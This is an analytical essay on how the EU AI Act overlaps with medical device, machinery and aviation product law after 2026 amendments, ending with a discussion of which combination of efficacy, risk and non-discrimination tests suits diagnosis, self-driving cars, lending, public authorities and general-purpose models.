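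EU law already keeps the verdicts partly separate. Under changes the European Parliament and Council made in July 2026, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. The authority must request it from the provider if necessary, and these bodies keep any powers they already had. A body that specialises in discrimination can then judge the provider's figures without running the product safety process itself. But it can do this only if it suspects a problem and has the staff to follow it up.

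### Where the AI Act meets product law

This dispute arises in EU law on medical devices and machinery, where legislators have to decide whether manufacturers should follow both the AI Act and the law on their product, or only a product law that includes some rules on AI.

#### Both laws at once

In June 2025, the EU's groups of national authorities for medical devices and for AI published non-binding joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. According to MDCG (2025), medical device law and the AI Act both apply to high-risk medical AI, because device law covers software risks but does not explicitly cover risks specific to AI. A manufacturer can include risks to fundamental rights in its existing risk management process, add the AI Act's quality requirements to its quality system, and keep one set of technical documents. This is close to what defenders of a single process want, although the manufacturer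 must still meet every requirement of both laws.

The AI Act's product rules cover only devices that a notified body must assess, so MDCG's table leaves out most devices in the lowest risk class and devices that a hospital makes for its own use under an exemption in device law. If a hospital built the X-ray tool under that exemption, the AI Act's requirements on biased data would not apply unless another part of the Act covered the tool, even though it could discriminate just as badly as a commercial product. Device classes measure danger to patients, so they are a poor way to decide who has to check for discrimination.

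#### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, alongside those laws. Hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to products covered by Section B laws, so the requirements can bind manufacturers only through the product laws themselves.

In March 2026, several business organisations called for product laws to contain the AI requirements for all products they already regulate, to avoid overlapping and conflicting duties. The European Parliament largely agreed, voting on 26 March to move the medical device laws to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported. Its position also covered the other product laws. But the final amendments moved only machinery, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

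The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, provide a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. Until suitable standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products in that section. It can do so only where the product law gives equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, a year before the requirements for medical AI apply. Either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

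Comparing the AI Act with medical device law one requirement at a time is a sensible way to remove duplication. Device law already requires detailed technical documentation, so the Commission could probably relax some of the AI Act's paperwork rules. Dropping the duty to look for discrimination would be much harder to justify. Device law requires clinical data that represent the intended patients, which helps to find unequal performance, but this does not replace a duty to prevent unlawful discrimination.

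#### Does it matter which law contains the requirements?

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, says that developers have to do the same things under either section. The requirements now apply directly, while under the other section legislators would have moved them into the device laws. The procedure is also the same, because the plan was always to have one integrated assessment.

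That is right if the move leaves the requirements unchanged. The law guarantees this fairly well for machinery, where the new rules must "reflect" those in the AI Act. In civil aviation, the July amendments require the Commission only to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it writes rules on AI safety components. A regulator can take a requirement into account and then decide against it. The staff, standards committees and notified bodies that work under a product law also have more experience with injuries than with discrimination, so they may interpret requirements about rights less strictly even when the wording is identical.

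Keeping two laws also has drawbacks. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions until late January 2028, about six months before the requirements for devices apply. After that they will need a designation under the AI Act, and a shortage of designated bodies could delay good products. The trade association MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that Parliament's approach would have given manufacturers legal certainty and still assured patients of robust requirements throughout a product's life. The association's members would save money under that approach, but legal certainty and robust requirements are compatible if the requirements really are the same.

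#### The planned reform of device law

The question is still open for medical devices, because the Commission proposed a separate reform of the device laws on 16 December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) warned that the AI Act's high-risk requirements might then no longer apply to medical devices. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the Commission would update the general safety and performance requirements in device law, "taking into account" the AI Act. The same wording is used for aviation, and it is weaker than the wording used for machinery.

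The Standing Committee of European Doctors cautioned that such a revision could make the AI Act's safeguards inapplicable, the European Parliament's research service reports. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, supports the reform and calls it the "critical vehicle" for addressing concerns that the July amendments left unresolved.

RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that the member states' health ministers reached a political agreement on their own compromise on 8 December 2026, but does not explain how it treats AI. The Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text before anything changes. TÜV-Verband, the German testing companies' association,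 says in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would mean fewer independent checks. Its members sell such checks, but the warning matters because the AI Act's product rules depend on them. If fewer medical devices needed checks by a notified body, fewer would count as high-risk under those rules, even if they stayed in Section A.

A good compromise would copy the machinery model. Device law could contain all the requirements, so that manufacturers deal with one law and one assessment. But the text should require the Commission to carry over the AI Act's protections of fundamental rights rather than just consider them. Equality bodies should also keep their access to the documentation.

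### Which design suits which decision

The best design depends largely on whether the people who bear the harm from a decision also get the benefit, and on whether anyone would notice if the system didn't work.

In diagnosis, the benefits and harms mostly fall on the same patients, so it is reasonable to weigh one against the other. A low fixed limit on harm could block a tool that saves many more people than it injures. But neither patients nor hospitals can easily tell whether a tool works, so the provider should have to prove the benefit separately. Equal treatment also needs its own limit, because gains for most patients do not justify unlawful treatment of the rest.

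Pedestrians bear some of the risk of self-driving vehicles without getting the benefit of the ride. Weighing risks against benefits is therefore suitable if there are also fixed limits on risk, including limits for particular places and for groups such as road workers. A separate efficacy test adds little, because passengers notice if a car doesn't take them where they want to go.

The case for separate tests is strongest in hiring and lending, because the company gets most of the benefit, rejected applicants bear the harm, and hardly anyone discovers the mistakes. A single test that weighed total benefits against total harms could let a bank's profits outweigh the losses of people it wrongly refused. The bank should therefore have to show that its model predicts repayment, even if no group does worse than another, and that it is lawful, however accurate it is. Small lenders would need cheap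 ways to do this, such as a shared test run by a public body.

For public authorities, legality has to come first, and efficacy is part of the proportionality test. A system that finds no more fraud than random checks would fail that test. A separate efficacy threshold may therefore be unnecessary, but the authority should still have to produce evidence that the system works. Otherwise, a court will have to assume that it does.

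The developer of a general-purpose model can show that certain harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, stay below a limit. But the model has no single benefit to test, so its efficacy can't be tested until someone chooses a use for it. Whoever chooses the use, such as a bank that wants to score mortgage applicants, should then have to show that the model works for it.
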